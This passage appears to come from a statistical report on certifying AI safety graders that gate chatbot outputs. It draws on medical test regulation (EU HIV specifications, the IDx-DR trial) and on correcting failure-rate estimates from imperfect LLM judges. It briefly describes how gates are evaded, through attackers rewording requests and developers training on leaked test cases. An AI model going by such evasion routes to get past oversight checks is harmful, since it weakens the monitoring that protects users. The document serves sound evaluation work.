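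A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The table gives points on the curves for graders A and B at a base rate of 1%, with net benefit measured in harmful outputs caught per 10,000 outputs. Passing every output has a net benefit of zero at any threshold.

| A miss costs | Threshold probability | Grader A | Grader B | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% | 0 | 80 | −890 |
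| 50 | 2.0% | 79 | 88 | −98 |
| 99 | 1.0% | 89 | 89 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 97 | 90 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98.9 | 90.0 | 99.0 |

If one expert thinks a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms and another thinks 2,000, they don't need to agree, because A is the better choice at any ratio from 99 to 8,910. If their figures are 50 and 500, they have to settle the disagreement, because 50 is outside that range. A certificate could therefore report the range of cost ratios over which the grader is the best available option. A developer justifying its required accuracy would find such a range easier to defend than one exact ratio.

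Vickers and colleagues also argue that nobody can avoid having a threshold. A model that gives a patient a 40% risk of cancer is useless for decisions if no doctor knows whether 40% is high or low. This seems true of gates too. An operator who sets a cut-off has already traded misses against false alarms, and *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* shows how to infer that trade-off from the cut-off. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For a gate, one can ask how many harmless answers people would block to stop one harmful one.

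Net benefit can also reorder graders that score well on other measures. The 2023 paper *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One was better at ranking patients by risk, with an area under the curve of 0.67 against 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than chance. But its predicted probabilities were less accurate, so the area under the curve wasn't enough to decide which model doctors should use. Similarly, a leaderboard isn't enough to choose a grader if it ranks graders by how well their scores separate harmful from safe outputs without specifying a cut-off.

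The method still needs the base rate in real use. If that rate is between 0.5% and 2%, the break-even ratio between A and B ranges from 199 down to 49, so this uncertainty matters as much as a fourfold uncertainty about costs. The formula also assigns every miss the same cost. A grader that misses mild insults can have the same sensitivity as one that misses instructions for making a weapon, so an operator who cares about the difference should calculate the cost of each category separately and add the results.

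### Whose costs count

The people who choose a gate don't bear all the harm from its mistakes. Suppose the public would consider one miss as harmful as 500 false alarms, but the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from misses and all of the harm from false alarms. The developer's ratio is then 50. At a base rate of 1%, it will prefer grader B, which does 3.4 times as much harm to the public as grader A.

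Developers do notice false alarms. *TWGuard* reports from field experience that they can substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs, and gives this as its reason for tracking the false positive rate. But the bias can also go the other way. A developer who fears bad press from one harmful answer, and hears little from people whose harmless questions went unanswered, may block too much. If the public's ratio were 50 and the developer counted false alarms at a tenth of their real cost, it would choose A, which has 1.7 times the error cost of B for the public.

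*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to conformity assessment from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls the risk of false certification the "consumer's risk" and the risk of false rejection the "producer's risk", after the party that usually bears each. The guide treats limits on these risks as business or policy decisions that depend on the consequences, and leaves those decisions outside its scope.

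For a public certificate, it makes most sense to weigh errors by their consequences for the public, including users whose harmless answers are blocked. The consequences for the developer will influence its decisions anyway. Korevaar and colleagues would have clinical experts weigh the consequences of errors, in some cases with patients or their advocates. For a health chatbot, that suggests asking both physicians and users. A survey can help, but its usefulness depends on what it asks. In one that Korevaar and colleagues cite, 67 of 84 paediatricians were willing to miss no more than 5% of strep infections. That answer doesn't show how many unnecessary prescriptions they would accept in return.

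Analysts can sometimes assign a dollar value to both types of error. *Cost-effectiveness of cerebrospinal biomarkers for the diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease* values avoiding a missed diagnosis at $9,954 and avoiding a false diagnosis at $11,345, then maps the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that would make a new test cost-effective at four levels of prevalence. False diagnoses cost more in this case because they lead to unnecessary treatment. A safety gate's false alarms may also be worse than its misses, particularly if its verdict has lasting consequences, such as closing a user's account.

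### How much risk of false certification to accept

The certification test makes errors of its own, and 5% is a convention. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* proposes choosing the error rate that minimises the cost-weighted average of the two kinds of error. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* also takes account of how often the hypothesis under test is true. For certification, let $\pi$ be the share of submitted graders that fall short, $\alpha$ the probability of certifying one of them, and $\beta$ the probability of refusing a good one. The expected cost per submitted grader is

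$$\pi\,\alpha\,K_c + (1-\pi)\,\beta\,K_r$$

where $K_c$ is the cost of a false certification and $K_r$ that of a false rejection. It has the same form as the cost of a gate.

For example, the earlier test required a sensitivity of 90% and allowed 11 misses in 179 harmful cases. The table gives the error rates for other limits on misses, assuming for simplicity that inadequate graders have a sensitivity of exactly 90% and good ones 95%. The last column gives the values of $\pi K_c / ((1-\pi)K_r)$ for which each limit has the lowest expected cost.

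| Misses permitted | False certification | False rejection | Cheapest at a weighted cost ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5% | 54% | 19 to 40 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 28% | 4.3 to 9.1 |
| 11 | 4.9% | 19% | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| 12 | 8.4% | 11% | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| 14 | 20% | 3.6% | 0.2 to 0.5 |

If half of the submitted graders are good enough, a 5% risk of false certification is right for this test when that error is between two and just over four times as bad as a false rejection. If it is 20 times as bad, the evaluator should permit only eight misses and accept that more than half of the good graders will fail.

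The right error rate also depends on the amount of data. With 500 harmful cases and a weighted cost ratio of 3, the lowest-cost rule has a false certification rate just under 1% and a false rejection rate of about 3%. The conventional fixed 5% rule would leave false certification at about 4% and cut false rejection to about 0.5%, so developers would get nearly all the benefit of the extra data.

Drug approval gives some idea of how much the best error rate can vary. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used US data on the burden of each disease to calculate the cost-minimising risk of approving an ineffective drug. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The standard threshold for both was 2.5%.

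Having no other gate is the equivalent, for a grader, of having no existing therapy. Suppose a system with no other gate produces a million outputs, 10,000 of them harmful. Refusing to certify a grader with 95% sensitivity lets through 9,500 harmful outputs that it would have stopped. A wrongly certified grader with 80% sensitivity still stops 8,000, so certifying it does damage only if it displaces a better gate or leads people to release a system they would otherwise have held back. The second danger is real because certificates are meant to encourage reliance. If the operator would keep the system offline until it had a certified gate, false certification is clearly the worse error, and keeping its risk below 5% is easier to defend.

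Vickers and colleagues would do without significance tests. They give the example of someone rushing home who has records of two bus routes and should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. That is good advice for an operator choosing between two gates for its own use, but a certifier is in a different position because the developer who submits the evidence profits from the result and knows more about the grader than the certifier does.

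*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that applicants can exploit a regulator that ignores their profit motive, and proposes rules under which applying with an ineffective product doesn't pay. Suppose a developer has a grader that falls just short of the required accuracy, and the test costs €30,000, roughly the cost of 17,900 labels at two minutes each and €50 an hour. With a 5% chance of passing, applying pays on average if the certificate is worth more than €600,000. If it is worth €6 million, the chance of passing has to be below 0.5% to deter the developer. Enrichment makes this worse because a cheaper test reduces what the developer loses by failing. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) builds on the same framework.

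Making the test stricter also discourages developers with good graders from applying. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) counts a good product as an error whether it fails the test or is never submitted. In its model, developers decide whether to apply and how many cases to test, and a more lenient threshold draws in weaker products. A developer whose product is below the standard does best with the smallest test allowed, so a certifier should set a minimum number of cases. When applied to data on three categories of drugs, the model suggests that the usual 5% threshold suits the median revenue. Certificates for graders could be worth far more or far less relative to the cost of testing, so that result gives little support for using 5% for graders.

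The probability that a certified grader meets the required accuracy depends on the share of submitted graders that meet it. In the example with 179 cases and 11 permitted misses, the test has a 5% risk of certifying a grader that falls just short. If half of the submitted graders fall just short, so do 5.6% of the certified ones. If nine out of ten submitted graders fall just short, that share rises to 35%. In a January 2026 draft on Bayesian methods, the FDA compares the probability that a trial's conclusion is correct to the predictive value of a diagnostic test. The FDA notes that drug trials almost always cap the risk of a false positive at 2.5%, but it also describes success criteria that minimise expected loss.

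## How medical diagnostic tests are approved

Regulators of medical tests have had to set pass marks based on the harm errors cause and on sample sizes. EU law sets the figures that HIV tests must meet. In the United States, the company behind IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, discussed its figures with the FDA and ran a trial with 900 participants. A certifier of safety graders could borrow much from both approaches, but probably not the figures themselves.

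### The EU's figures for HIV tests

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) sets "common specifications" for certain high-risk laboratory tests. The European Commission wrote them because some of the legal requirements had no harmonised standards. The accuracy of safety graders has none either. The specifications have applied since 25 July 2024. Manufacturers must follow them or, according to the Commission's overview page, show that another solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well.

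The table lists the main requirements for a first-line HIV test, which a laboratory runs before any confirmatory test. The numbers and pass marks come from the annex. The last column shows the exact bound, described earlier, for the worst result that still passes.

| Specimens | Minimum number | Pass mark | Lower bound after a bare pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-1 positive | 400 | All detected | 99.3% |
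| HIV-2 positive | 100 | All detected | 97.0% |
| Subtypes other than B | 40 | All detected | 92.8% |
| Positive serum no more than a day old | 25 | All detected | 88.7% |
| Each available HIV-1 subtype | 3 | All detected | 36.8% |
| Unselected blood donors | 5,000 | 99.5% specificity | 99.3% |

The pass mark for sensitivity is very strict. If the 500 positive specimens were drawn at random, a test with a true sensitivity of 99.9% would fail 39% of the time by missing at least one. In practice, the manufacturer selects specimens already known to be positive, so failures are probably rarer and the bounds in the table are probably somewhat too favorable.

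The pass mark, as worded, is circular. The regulation defines a "true positive" as a specimen known to be positive that the device has classified correctly, and the annex then requires the device to identify all "true positive specimens" as positive. Taken literally, any test would meet this requirement. Readers are unlikely to misunderstand the intention, but anyone drafting a standard for graders should avoid the same mistake.

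The pass mark for specificity is more lenient because it applies to the observed share, not the lower bound. A test can pass with 25 false positives among 5,000 donors. A test with a true specificity of 99.4%, below the mark, would pass about 21% of the time. The annex would have to allow at most 16 false positives to hold the risk of false certification to 5%. A test with no false positives would support a specificity of at least 99.94%. The regulation also counts a false positive only if the specimen reacts again when the laboratory repeats the test.

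This difference in strictness makes sense because an infection missed in donated blood can spread to the recipient, whereas a confirmatory test can correct a false positive.

### Early infections and misleading specimens

Early infections are the hardest for an antibody test to detect because a recently infected person has few or no antibodies. The annex therefore requires the manufacturer to test at least 30 "seroconversion panels", each a series of blood samples taken at short intervals as antibodies appear, starting with a negative sample. The manufacturer must also test at least 40 specimens from the earliest stage of infection, when the virus or one of its proteins is detectable but first-line antibody tests do not yet react.

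For these early stages, the requirement depends on what existing tests can do. A new test must detect every seroconversion specimen that first-line antibody tests already detect. Its sensitivity across the whole seroconversion period must also "represent the state of the art", which the annex doesn't define numerically. The requirement becomes stricter as better tests reach the market, without needing an amendment, but manufacturers can't calculate in advance exactly what they have to achieve.

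The annex also requires manufacturers to test specimens that might give a false positive. At least 200 must come from hospital patients, and at least 100 from people whose blood could interfere with the test, such as pregnant women, recently vaccinated people and patients with related viral infections. The annex sets no numerical pass mark for either group. Manufacturers must identify any limitations they find with these specimens, which at least warns laboratories.

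When results conflict, the manufacturer must resolve them as far as possible, using other devices, a different marker, the patient's diagnosis or later specimens from the same person. This resembles discrepant resolution, which the FDA advises against. The practice is less risky for HIV tests than for safety graders. An infected person normally develops antibodies within weeks, so a later specimen can reveal the infection, but waiting does not reveal whether a chatbot's answer breached a policy.

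### Scarce specimens and independent laboratories

Manufacturers objected that they could not obtain some of the required specimens. The trade group MedTech Europe told the Commission that hepatitis C genotype 6 specimens without antibodies were "apparently impossible to obtain" and that genotypes 4 and 5 seemed unavailable, MedTech Dive reported. The group also called certain mutant hepatitis B specimens very rare and warned that shortages could interrupt the supply of tests. The Commission kept the disputed requirements. For hepatitis C, it allows manufacturers to justify the absence of an unavailable genotype, an exception already in its draft. The HIV annex requires only "available" subtypes, which avoids part of the problem.

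In August 2024 the European Commission's services drafted an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... of XXX amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024). It would add specifications for tests for hepatitis E, two parasites and four viruses, including dengue and Zika, and would apply two years after entering into force. For first-line HIV antibody tests, the draft annex from the European Commission (2024) changes the table titles but not the specimen numbers or pass marks. In April 2026 the Commission's list of adopted specifications still contained only the 2022 regulation.

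*From IVDD to IVDR* (Agrenius, Carnielli and colleagues, 2026) describes how designated EU reference laboratories began independently checking manufacturers' evidence for HIV and hepatitis tests in October 2024. The manufacturer supplies the device and any equipment needed, and the laboratory tests whether the claimed performance meets the common specifications. The laboratory has 60 days to send a written opinion to the notified body, which halts certification if the opinion is negative. The laboratories may not have financial ties to the industry. Under the older rules, notified bodies could instead watch the manufacturer run its own tests.

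### What the IDx-DR trial proved

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, damage that calls for a visit to an eye specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study that led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine. The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Of these, 819 had both a usable reference label and a result from the system, and 198 of the 819 had more than mild retinopathy.

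IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198, and correctly passed 556 of the 621 people without the disease. The paper's headline figures come from a statistical model and differ slightly from those raw shares of 87.4% and 89.5%:

| | Value in the null hypothesis | Stated target | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

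The abstract reports that the system exceeded its "superiority endpoints" of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The whole interval for specificity is above the target, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so only the estimate is above 85%.

The paper's statistical section explains how the trial could still succeed. The trial had to show both that sensitivity was above 75% and that specificity was above 77.5%, each tested at a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the true values assumed when planning the sample size. The planned sample of 149 diseased patients confirms this, because it gives about an 85% chance of showing a sensitivity above 75% if the true value is 85%, and the planners wanted a power of at least 85%. If the null hypothesis had been 85%, a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would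 have had at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

The trial showed that IDx-DR's sensitivity is above 75% and, at the same confidence level, above about 81%. It did not show that sensitivity is above 85%, because a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would detect at least 173 of the 198 diseased patients, as IDx-DR did, about one time in five. To show sensitivity above 85% with 198 patients, IDx-DR could have missed at most 19, and it missed 25. If its true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,000 diseased patients, ten times as many, for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 85%.

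By the paper's definition of success, the trial would have passed the sensitivity test by detecting 161 of the 198 patients, or 81%. In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA calls 85.0% and 82.5% "performance thresholds", so it may have expected the estimates to exceed those figures as well. A buyer who reads only that the threshold was 85% could easily think the trial proved more than it did. A grader's certificate should therefore state the null-hypothesis value and the lower bound next to the estimate.

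According to both documents, the targets reflected expected enrolment as well as regulatory requirements. Neither document derives them from the harm errors would cause, though the FDA does discuss that harm when it weighs benefits against risks. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can find what an earlier one missed, and patients are supposed to see an eye specialist anyway. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same standard. A sensitivity between 80% and 90% may therefore be acceptable here, though it would be far too low for screening donated blood.

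The FDA also wrote rules for later devices of the same type, and these set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. They require confidence intervals for every measure and forbid treating several samples from one patient as independent without justification. Without fixed minimums, the figures can be set to suit each device, but somebody has to negotiate them, whereas under the EU's approach to HIV tests every manufacturer knows the pass mark in advance.

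### A reference that saw more than the system

The reference labels in the trial came from a specialised reading centre in Wisconsin. After staff at each clinic ran IDx-DR, a certified photographer took a separate set of images with a different camera. These images showed depth and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the ones IDx-DR used. Three experienced readers graded them, and the majority grade became the label. The photographers and readers never saw the system's results.

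This made the test harder than earlier ones. An almost identical version of the system had 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where experts had labelled the same flat images that the software analysed. If disease was invisible in those images, the experts and the software could both miss it, and this would count as agreement. Abràmoff and colleagues give this as one probable reason for the drop to 87%, along with poorer images from newly trained clinic staff and a less selective choice of patients.

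Even this reference missed some disease. Scans of retinal thickness showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but the readers had identified only six of them from the photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19. When the researchers added the scan results to the definition of disease, IDx-DR's sensitivity fell from 87.2% to 85.9%.

### Missing results

Some participants had no usable result. The reading centre did not complete a grading for 40 of them, and IDx-DR rejected the images of another 33 as too poor to analyse. (The FDA's summary gives 35 and 38 in places, with the same total.)

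The researchers calculated a worst case by assuming that the system had been wrong about all 40 ungraded participants. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, which is still above 75% but entirely below 85%. The interval looks too narrow. A sensitivity of 80.7% implies around 214 diseased patients, and an ordinary binomial interval for that number runs from about 75% to 86%. In the worst case, the trial may therefore have only barely shown that sensitivity exceeds 75%.

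Ten of the 33 people with unreadable images had the disease, but the main sensitivity figure leaves them out. Counting them as misses would give a sensitivity of 83% (173 of 208). However, the FDA's summary says that a patient without a result should be retested or referred to a specialist. If clinics refer all 33, the ten with the disease get the care they need, and sensitivity becomes 88%. The 23 without the disease count as false alarms, which lowers the raw specificity from 89.5% to 86%.

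Graders have unreadable cases too, for instance when a language model refuses to judge a violent text, runs out of time or returns an answer that the software can't parse. An evaluator should count such a case as a flag if the gate then blocks the output, and as a pass if the gate lets it through. If the evaluator drops these cases, the results won't describe the grader as it will be used. The EU regulation has a related measure, the "whole system failure rate", which is how often the entire process fails when someone follows the manufacturer's instructions.

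### Recruiting high-risk patients

Partway through the trial, the organisers began seeking patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who were more likely to have retinopathy. The trial's statistician activated this plan without seeing the system's results or the disease grades. Of the 819 analysable participants, 319 were recruited this way, and 101 of those (32%) had retinopathy, compared with 97 of the other 500 (19%). Without the targeted recruitment, a trial of the same size would have included about 159 patients with retinopathy instead of 198.

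The researchers selected patients by a risk factor, not by the appearance of the retina, so the selection didn't directly favour easy images, but it may have brought in more severe disease. IDx-DR caught every patient above a certain severity on the standard scale, so its misses came mostly from milder cases, and a sample with more severe disease would raise its measured sensitivity. The researchers planned to correct specificity for enrichment but not sensitivity, explaining that they had wanted to shift the frequency of severe cases. The raw and modelled sensitivities differ by only 0.2 points, but this is little evidence of how the system would have performed in an unenriched group.

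Enrichment also affected the predictive values in the FDA's summary. A positive result was right 73% of the time in the trial. With the same raw sensitivity and specificity, it would be right about 67% of the time in a population where 19% have the disease.

### What a certifier of graders can copy

The HIV annex translates quite well into a plan for a grader's test set:

| HIV test | Safety grader |
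|---|---|
| Separate minimums for HIV-1 and HIV-2 | Separate minimums for each main language or type of system |
| At least three specimens per subtype | A few harmful outputs from every category in the policy |
| Seroconversion panels | Conversations that slowly turn harmful, cut off at several points |
| Unselected blood donors | A random sample of ordinary safe traffic |
| Hospital patients | Safe outputs on high-risk topics |
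| Potentially cross-reacting specimens | Safe outputs that look harmful, such as a leaflet on poisons |

The seroconversion panel seems the most useful of these ideas. In a long conversation or a log of an agent's actions, the main concern is often how soon the grader detects the harm. Running the grader on the same log cut off after each step would measure this, but the resulting cases are not independent and can't count as separate trials.

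Small quotas can reveal blind spots but can't certify performance in a category. If a grader must catch all three cases of some kind of harm, one that misses 80% of such cases would pass less than 1% of the time, but one that misses half would pass one time in eight.

The EU also sets minimum sample sizes in law. A legal minimum would stop developers with weak graders from choosing the small tests they prefer. The company behind IDx-DR paid for its trial, and the company's founder was the paper's first author, but the organisers limited the company's influence. A contractor locked the software before the first patient, held the results and carried out all maintenance until the data were final. Nobody looked at interim results. A certifier could do the same with a grader by freezing the model, prompt and cut-off on its own servers.

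The researchers registered the trial before it began, so readers can see later changes. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multi-center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, shows that the company amended the protocol in 2023, six years after enrolment ended, to add an analysis of retinal swelling. That analysis may be sound, but it wasn't part of the original test.

The reviewers who provide a grader's reference labels should also have more information than the grader. If they see only the same text, both may accept a confident but false statement about a drug. Reviewers would catch some of these errors if they could check a pharmacology database or the files an agent changed.

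The FDA's summary also describes a repeatability test in which operators photographed 24 people ten times each, on two cameras. For 23 of them, every usable set of images produced the same verdict, and for the other person, nine of ten did. A grader that gives different verdicts on the same case has no single verdict to certify, and running a language model several times on identical cases would cost far less than the camera test.

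### Where the comparison fails

The pass marks for medical tests don't transfer to safety graders. The language model judge in *StepShield*, which has a sensitivity of 95.4%, would almost certainly fail a test as strict as the EU's, which requires detecting all 500 positives. It would almost always pass a test of whether sensitivity exceeds 75%, the threshold in the IDx-DR trial. A certifier has to set a threshold between these two, using base rates and the consequences of each kind of error.

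Even 99.5% specificity may be too low for a grader that gates outputs. A million safe outputs would produce 5,000 false alarms, and a grader that blocks outputs without review has no equivalent of a confirmatory test to correct them.

Medical tests also detect conditions whose definitions are fairly stable. Whether a person has HIV doesn't depend on anyone's policy, and doctors have known the lesions that define retinopathy for many decades. Medical definitions do change, as the added scan in the IDx-DR trial shows, but usually slowly. A company can rewrite its policy on medical advice in an afternoon. Some of the reference labels are then wrong, and the measured accuracy applies to the old policy.

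Much of MedTech Europe's difficulty doesn't apply to safety graders, because physical specimens are expensive and sometimes unobtainable, while anyone can write another harmful chatbot reply. Invented replies may not resemble real ones, however. For medical tests, the annex to the Commission's draft amendment lists synthetic DNA as a possible replacement for specimens of rare hepatitis B genotypes. A certifier of safety graders could likewise accept invented cases for rare harms if it reports them separately.

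But text is also easy to copy, and a developer who obtains a grader's test cases can train the grader on them and get a perfect score without improving its performance on anything else. An HIV test doesn't learn from specimens, so the EU can publish exactly which kinds it must detect. A grader's certifier, however, has to keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, which adds labelling costs that don't arise with a collection of frozen blood samples.

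Finally, neither medical test faces an adversary. HIV mutates, and the regulation requires specimens that reflect this variety, but nobody redesigns the virus to evade a particular test. People who want harmful answers do reword their requests until an answer gets past the gate. Repeating an eye screening makes it safer, because next year's test may find what this year's missed, but repeated attempts on a gate make it less safe. If a gate stops 95% of harmful answers and its errors are independent, someone who gets the model to produce 20 harmful answers has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the gate, and an attacker who learns from each failure will probably do better.

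## Estimating a system's failure rate with an imperfect grader

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same correction lets an evaluator estimate a system's failure rate with an imperfect grader. Automated graders are so cheap to run that an evaluator may have 10,000 verdicts from a grader and only a few hundred from people. How much the grader's verdicts improve the estimate depends largely on how often the system fails. They can be worth thousands of human labels at a failure rate of 25%, but at 1% some methods give worse estimates with them than without them.

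### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The share of outputs flagged, $f$, is the sum of the correct flags, $r \cdot Se$, and the false alarms, $(1-r)(1-Sp)$, where $r$ is the system's failure rate. Solving for $r$ gives the correction that the first section applied to its table:

$$r = \frac{f - (1-Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the share of outputs that the grader would flag on a system that never fails. The denominator is Youden's index, which measures how much the share of flagged outputs rises as the failure rate goes from 0% to 100%. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%, the index is 0.5, so the correction doubles any error in the numerator. If the index is zero, the grader flags harmful and safe outputs at the same rate, and no correction can recover the failure rate from its verdicts.

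Without the correction, the share of flagged outputs can overstate or understate the true failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, which therefore overstates failure rates below 25% and understates those above. These figures follow this report's definitions. The paper counts "correct" as positive, so it swaps the two terms.

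The corrected failure rate can also fall outside the possible range. If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 1.5% of outputs, the formula gives a failure rate of −0.6%. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%, which is reasonable, but a negative estimate is also a sign that the uncertainty in the false positive rate is about as large as the failure rate.

### How precise the corrected figure is

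The estimate has three sources of uncertainty: the share of flags, the sensitivity and the specificity. Suppose the grader labels $n$ outputs, and people label a calibration set with $m_h$ harmful and $m_s$ safe cases. Converted to the notation used here, the variance in Lee and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{r^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_h} + \frac{(1-r)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_s}\right]$$

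Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on human labels, so they limit precision no matter how many outputs are graded.

To calculate the interval, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each group of calibration cases, make a similar adjustment to the share of flags, and shift the interval's centre slightly. The imaginary verdicts prevent a perfect score on a few cases from being treated as proof that the grader makes no errors. In simulations with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 calibration labels, the 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every failure rate they tried. At all but a few of those rates, an interval calculated from the raw share of flags almost never contained the true value.

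Valid intervals can still be wide. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models answered better. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues also give a planning example, in which a grader with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 70% of a very large set of outputs. They estimate that an interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 calibration labels, split equally between harmful and safe cases. The corrected failure rate in this example is 100%, so the interval can extend only downward and the safe labels hardly matter. Even so, their formula gives an interval of about 13 points with 100 labels of each kind, and getting below ten takes about 180 of each. A planner should therefore read the figure as 200 of each kind. At a failure rate of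 25%, the same grader would need about 540 labels in total.

### Dividing the labels between harmful and safe cases

An equal split is seldom the best one. Lee and colleagues show that, for an accurate grader, the interval is narrowest when

$$\frac{m_h}{m_s} \approx \frac{f}{1-f}\sqrt{\frac{1-Se}{1-Sp}}$$

They suggest first labelling about ten harmful and ten safe cases to roughly estimate the two error rates, then using this rule to split the rest of the budget between the two kinds. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the rule gives seven harmful cases for every ten safe ones at a failure rate of 25%, and one harmful case for every 15 safe ones at a failure rate of 1%.

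The rule uses the share of flags as a stand-in for the failure rate, which works badly when most flags are false alarms. At a failure rate of 1%, minimising the variance directly gives one harmful case for every 46 safe ones. Using 15 or 46 safe cases per harmful one makes little difference to the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. By contrast, harmful cases are usually the ones that run short when certifying a grader as a gate.

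### When human labels alone do better

People who can label a calibration set could instead label a random sample of the system's outputs and count the failures. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are both $q$, and the evaluator has plenty of labels and unlimited graded outputs, the grader reduces the variance only when

$$r(1-r) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

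| Sensitivity and specificity | Failure rates at which the grader helps |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6.3% to 93.7% |
| 99% | 1.0% to 99.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% to 99.9% |

For accurate graders, the lowest failure rate this method can usefully measure is close to the grader's own error rate. For example, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs is of little use for measuring a failure rate of 0.5%.

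### Testing a system against a limit

A certifier usually needs a decision as well as an estimate. In the test by Feng and colleagues, introduced in the first section, the null hypothesis is that the system's failure rate is at or above a tolerated limit, $r_0$.

Their test starts with the calibration set, which gives estimates of the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate. These convert the limit on failures into a limit on flags:

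$$f_0 = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,r_0$$

A system that fails exactly at the limit would have this share of its outputs flagged, on average. The evaluator then lowers the bar to allow for chance, in the grader's verdicts and in the calibration set. For a 5% risk of false certification, the critical value is

$$f_c = f_0 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{f_0(1-f_0)}{n} + \frac{r_0^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_h} + \frac{(1-r_0)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_s}}$$

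Finally, the grader labels the large set, and the evaluator certifies the system if the share it flags is below the critical value $f_c$. Fewer calibration labels lower $f_c$, so knowing less about the grader normally makes certification harder.

Feng and colleagues' theorem caps the risk at 5% plus an error term, so the guarantee is approximate, although they describe it as a guarantee for finite samples. The error term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size, but the theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality. The guarantee can therefore be poor when there are few labels.

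Suppose the limit is 25%, the grader's true sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%, and the calibration set has 1,000 safe cases but only ten harmful ones. There is an 11% chance that the grader flags all ten harmful cases. The estimated sensitivity is then 100% and its variance term is zero, which makes the critical value so high that a system failing exactly 25% of the time is almost certain to pass. The real risk of false certification is therefore about 11%. With 30 harmful cases, it is still about 9%.

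In worked examples by Feng and colleagues, estimates from small calibration sets varied widely. They tested one hate-speech classifier with one judge and drew several sets of 25 comments. The estimated false positive rate was 52.9% in one set and 0% in another. They picked these sets to illustrate disagreements between methods, so the spread is probably wider than usual. In the first set, the inflated estimate raised the critical value so far that the test certified the classifier even though its failure rate was 41% and the limit was 30%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may lose precision when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare, and they suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds in future work.

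### A 1% limit

The method's main weakness appears at low safety limits, which are common. Suppose the limit is 1% and a grader labels 10,000 outputs. The grader has an estimated sensitivity of 90% and an estimated false positive rate of 2%, based on 100 outputs labeled harmful and 1,000 labeled safe.

The limit on the flag rate is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 2.88%. In millionths, the terms inside the square root are 2.8 for the graded outputs, 0.1 for the harmful labels and 19.2 for the safe labels. The square root of their sum is 0.47 percentage points, and 1.645 times that is 0.77. Subtracting this from 2.88% gives a critical value of 2.11%, so the system passes if the grader flags at most 210 of the 10,000 outputs.

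A system that never fails would get about 200 flags, all of them false alarms. A system can get only about ten more than that and still pass, so one that truly fails about 0.12% of the time has an even chance of passing. Even a system that never fails would pass only about 60% of the time, because the estimated false positive rate varies between calibration sets.

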